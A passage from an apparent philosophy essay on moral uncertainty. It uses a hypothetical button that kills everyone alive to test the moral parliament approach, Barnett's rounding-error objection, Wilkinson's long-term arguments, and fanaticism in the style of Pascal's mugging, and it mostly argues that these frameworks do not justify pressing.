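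In the button case, 99 delegates would represent threshold deontology and one would represent the total view. The 99 would make large concessions to avoid what they believed was a 1 percent chance of everyone's death. If the agent could instead build a careful AGI that was 90 percent likely to produce the same population, they could offer to vote for that. The lone delegate should accept, since the expected number of future lives would rise from 10¹⁴ to 9 × 10¹⁵. If the only options are to press or refuse, the delegates have nothing to trade within this decision, and pressing loses by 99 votes to one, however large the future population would be.

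This result is attractive, but a parliament's majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three equally probable theories rank three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. An agent who consults the parliament about two options at a time could switch from A to C, then to B, then back to A. He could avoid this by asking it to settle every decision of his life in one session, but no one could do that. Newberry and Ord also admit that choosing the parliament's exact rules may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

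An agent who is unsure which moral theory is right will probably also be unsure which of these rules is right. If he weighs the rules by their probabilities and by how much is at stake under each, the rule that counts lives may again outweigh the others.

### Do the living become a rounding error?

Barnett objects that once more than 10²³ potential people have significant moral weight, the billions who already exist become a rounding error. He finds this view ghastly and says he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does. He is arguing against the claim that we should delay AI for the sake of future generations, but his objection has even more force against pressing the button, because that kills everyone who already exists.

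The total view doesn't ignore the living. Its defenders can answer that it counts each living person exactly as much as each future one, and that there are far more future people. Similarly, a town of a thousand still counts when the rest of the country outvotes it. But the button would kill the living, and being outvoted on whether you may live is very different from being outvoted on where to build a railway.

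Refusing to let large numbers dominate also has costs. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, examines what someone has to give up in order to deny that benefits to the far future can ever outweigh benefits to people alive now. One of his arguments starts with a choice between two outcomes:

- One present person has a great life, and two future people have lives that are only okay.
- The same present person has an okay life, and two different future people have great lives.

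Imagine a third outcome, with the same people as the first, in which the present person and one future person have great lives and the other future person has an okay one. It is better than the first outcome because it is better for one person and worse for nobody. Like the second outcome, it contains two great lives and one okay life. If it doesn't matter who has which life, the second and third outcomes are equally good, so the second is better than the first.

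Someone with a person-affecting view will reply that it does matter who has which life. Wilkinson anticipates this and reaches the same conclusion from a weaker assumption, that we can always compare two outcomes containing the same number of people. A person could deny this too, but would then have to say that many ordinary policies can't be compared with their alternatives, because they affect who is born.

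Both arguments assume that there will be future people whatever we choose, so they don't apply if the alternative to pressing is an empty future. By another of Wilkinson's principles, which does apply, an outcome is better if it has more total well-being, a higher average and less inequality. A vast population of successors who all lived extremely well could beat the eight billion people alive today on all three counts. Wilkinson acknowledges that some plausible theories violate this principle, so rejecting it may not be hard to defend.

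His conclusions are about which outcomes are better, and he says they don't imply that we should help the long-term future "by whatever means are necessary". Barnett could therefore accept that effects on future people largely determine which outcome is better and still think it monstrous to kill anyone for their sake. But he would then have to reject weighing moral theories by their probability, because that method lets a 1 percent credence in the total view override a 99 percent credence in the constraint against killing.

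### Small chances of enormous value

The same difficulty arises with uncertainty about facts. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed man asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite reward you name. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you name a large enough reward, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a gamble on a large enough prize is better than a sure good, however unlikely the prize.

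The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to avoid fanaticism, each with serious problems. An agent could ignore very small probabilities, but any cut-off seems arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Or he could return to the idea of a ceiling on value. Saving a life would then matter less if he had already saved many others. Near the ceiling, he would also prefer some chance of saving a certain number of people to a very slightly smaller chance of saving any larger number.

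One argument for a form of fanaticism relies on each person's own prospects. Suppose you can either give a benefit to one person out of *n*, chosen at random, or take a 1 in *n* chance of giving a slightly larger benefit to all of them. Each person has a 1 in *n* chance of benefiting either way, but the gamble offers a larger benefit, so it is better for each of them. If *n* is a trillion, you should therefore give up a certain benefit to one person for one chance in a trillion of benefiting everyone. But fanaticism also implies that some gambles are better than any of their possible outcomes, and people who accept such gambles will sometimes give something up to avoid information.

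Greaves and Ord think their own examples are more like insurance than like Pascal's mugging. People sensibly insure their homes although the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1 percent, and an honest inquirer should probably give the total and critical-level views at least 1 percent. So the agent can't dismiss his 1 percent credence in the total view as too small to matter. But if there were 10³⁰ successors, weighing by probability would favour pressing even at a credence of one in 10¹⁷, and that case looks much more like the mugging.

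They also defend their results by arguing that the recommended acts are not repugnant, since most people already think it would be bad for humanity to die out. This defence doesn't cover the button, because killing everyone is repugnant. The button is closer to another of their examples, in which someone has a tiny credence that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely good. They think no theory of uncertainty should let that credence decide what he does. The total view deserves far more credence than that idea, but pressing the button is also far worse than burning cats if the total view is false.

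The argument from individual prospects doesn't support pressing either. It works because the gamble is better for everyone involved, whereas pressing the button is worse for everyone now alive. To establish full fanaticism, the argument needs a further premise, such as that adding enough good lives can make up for any loss. Anyone who thinks new lives can't make up for deaths will reject that premise.
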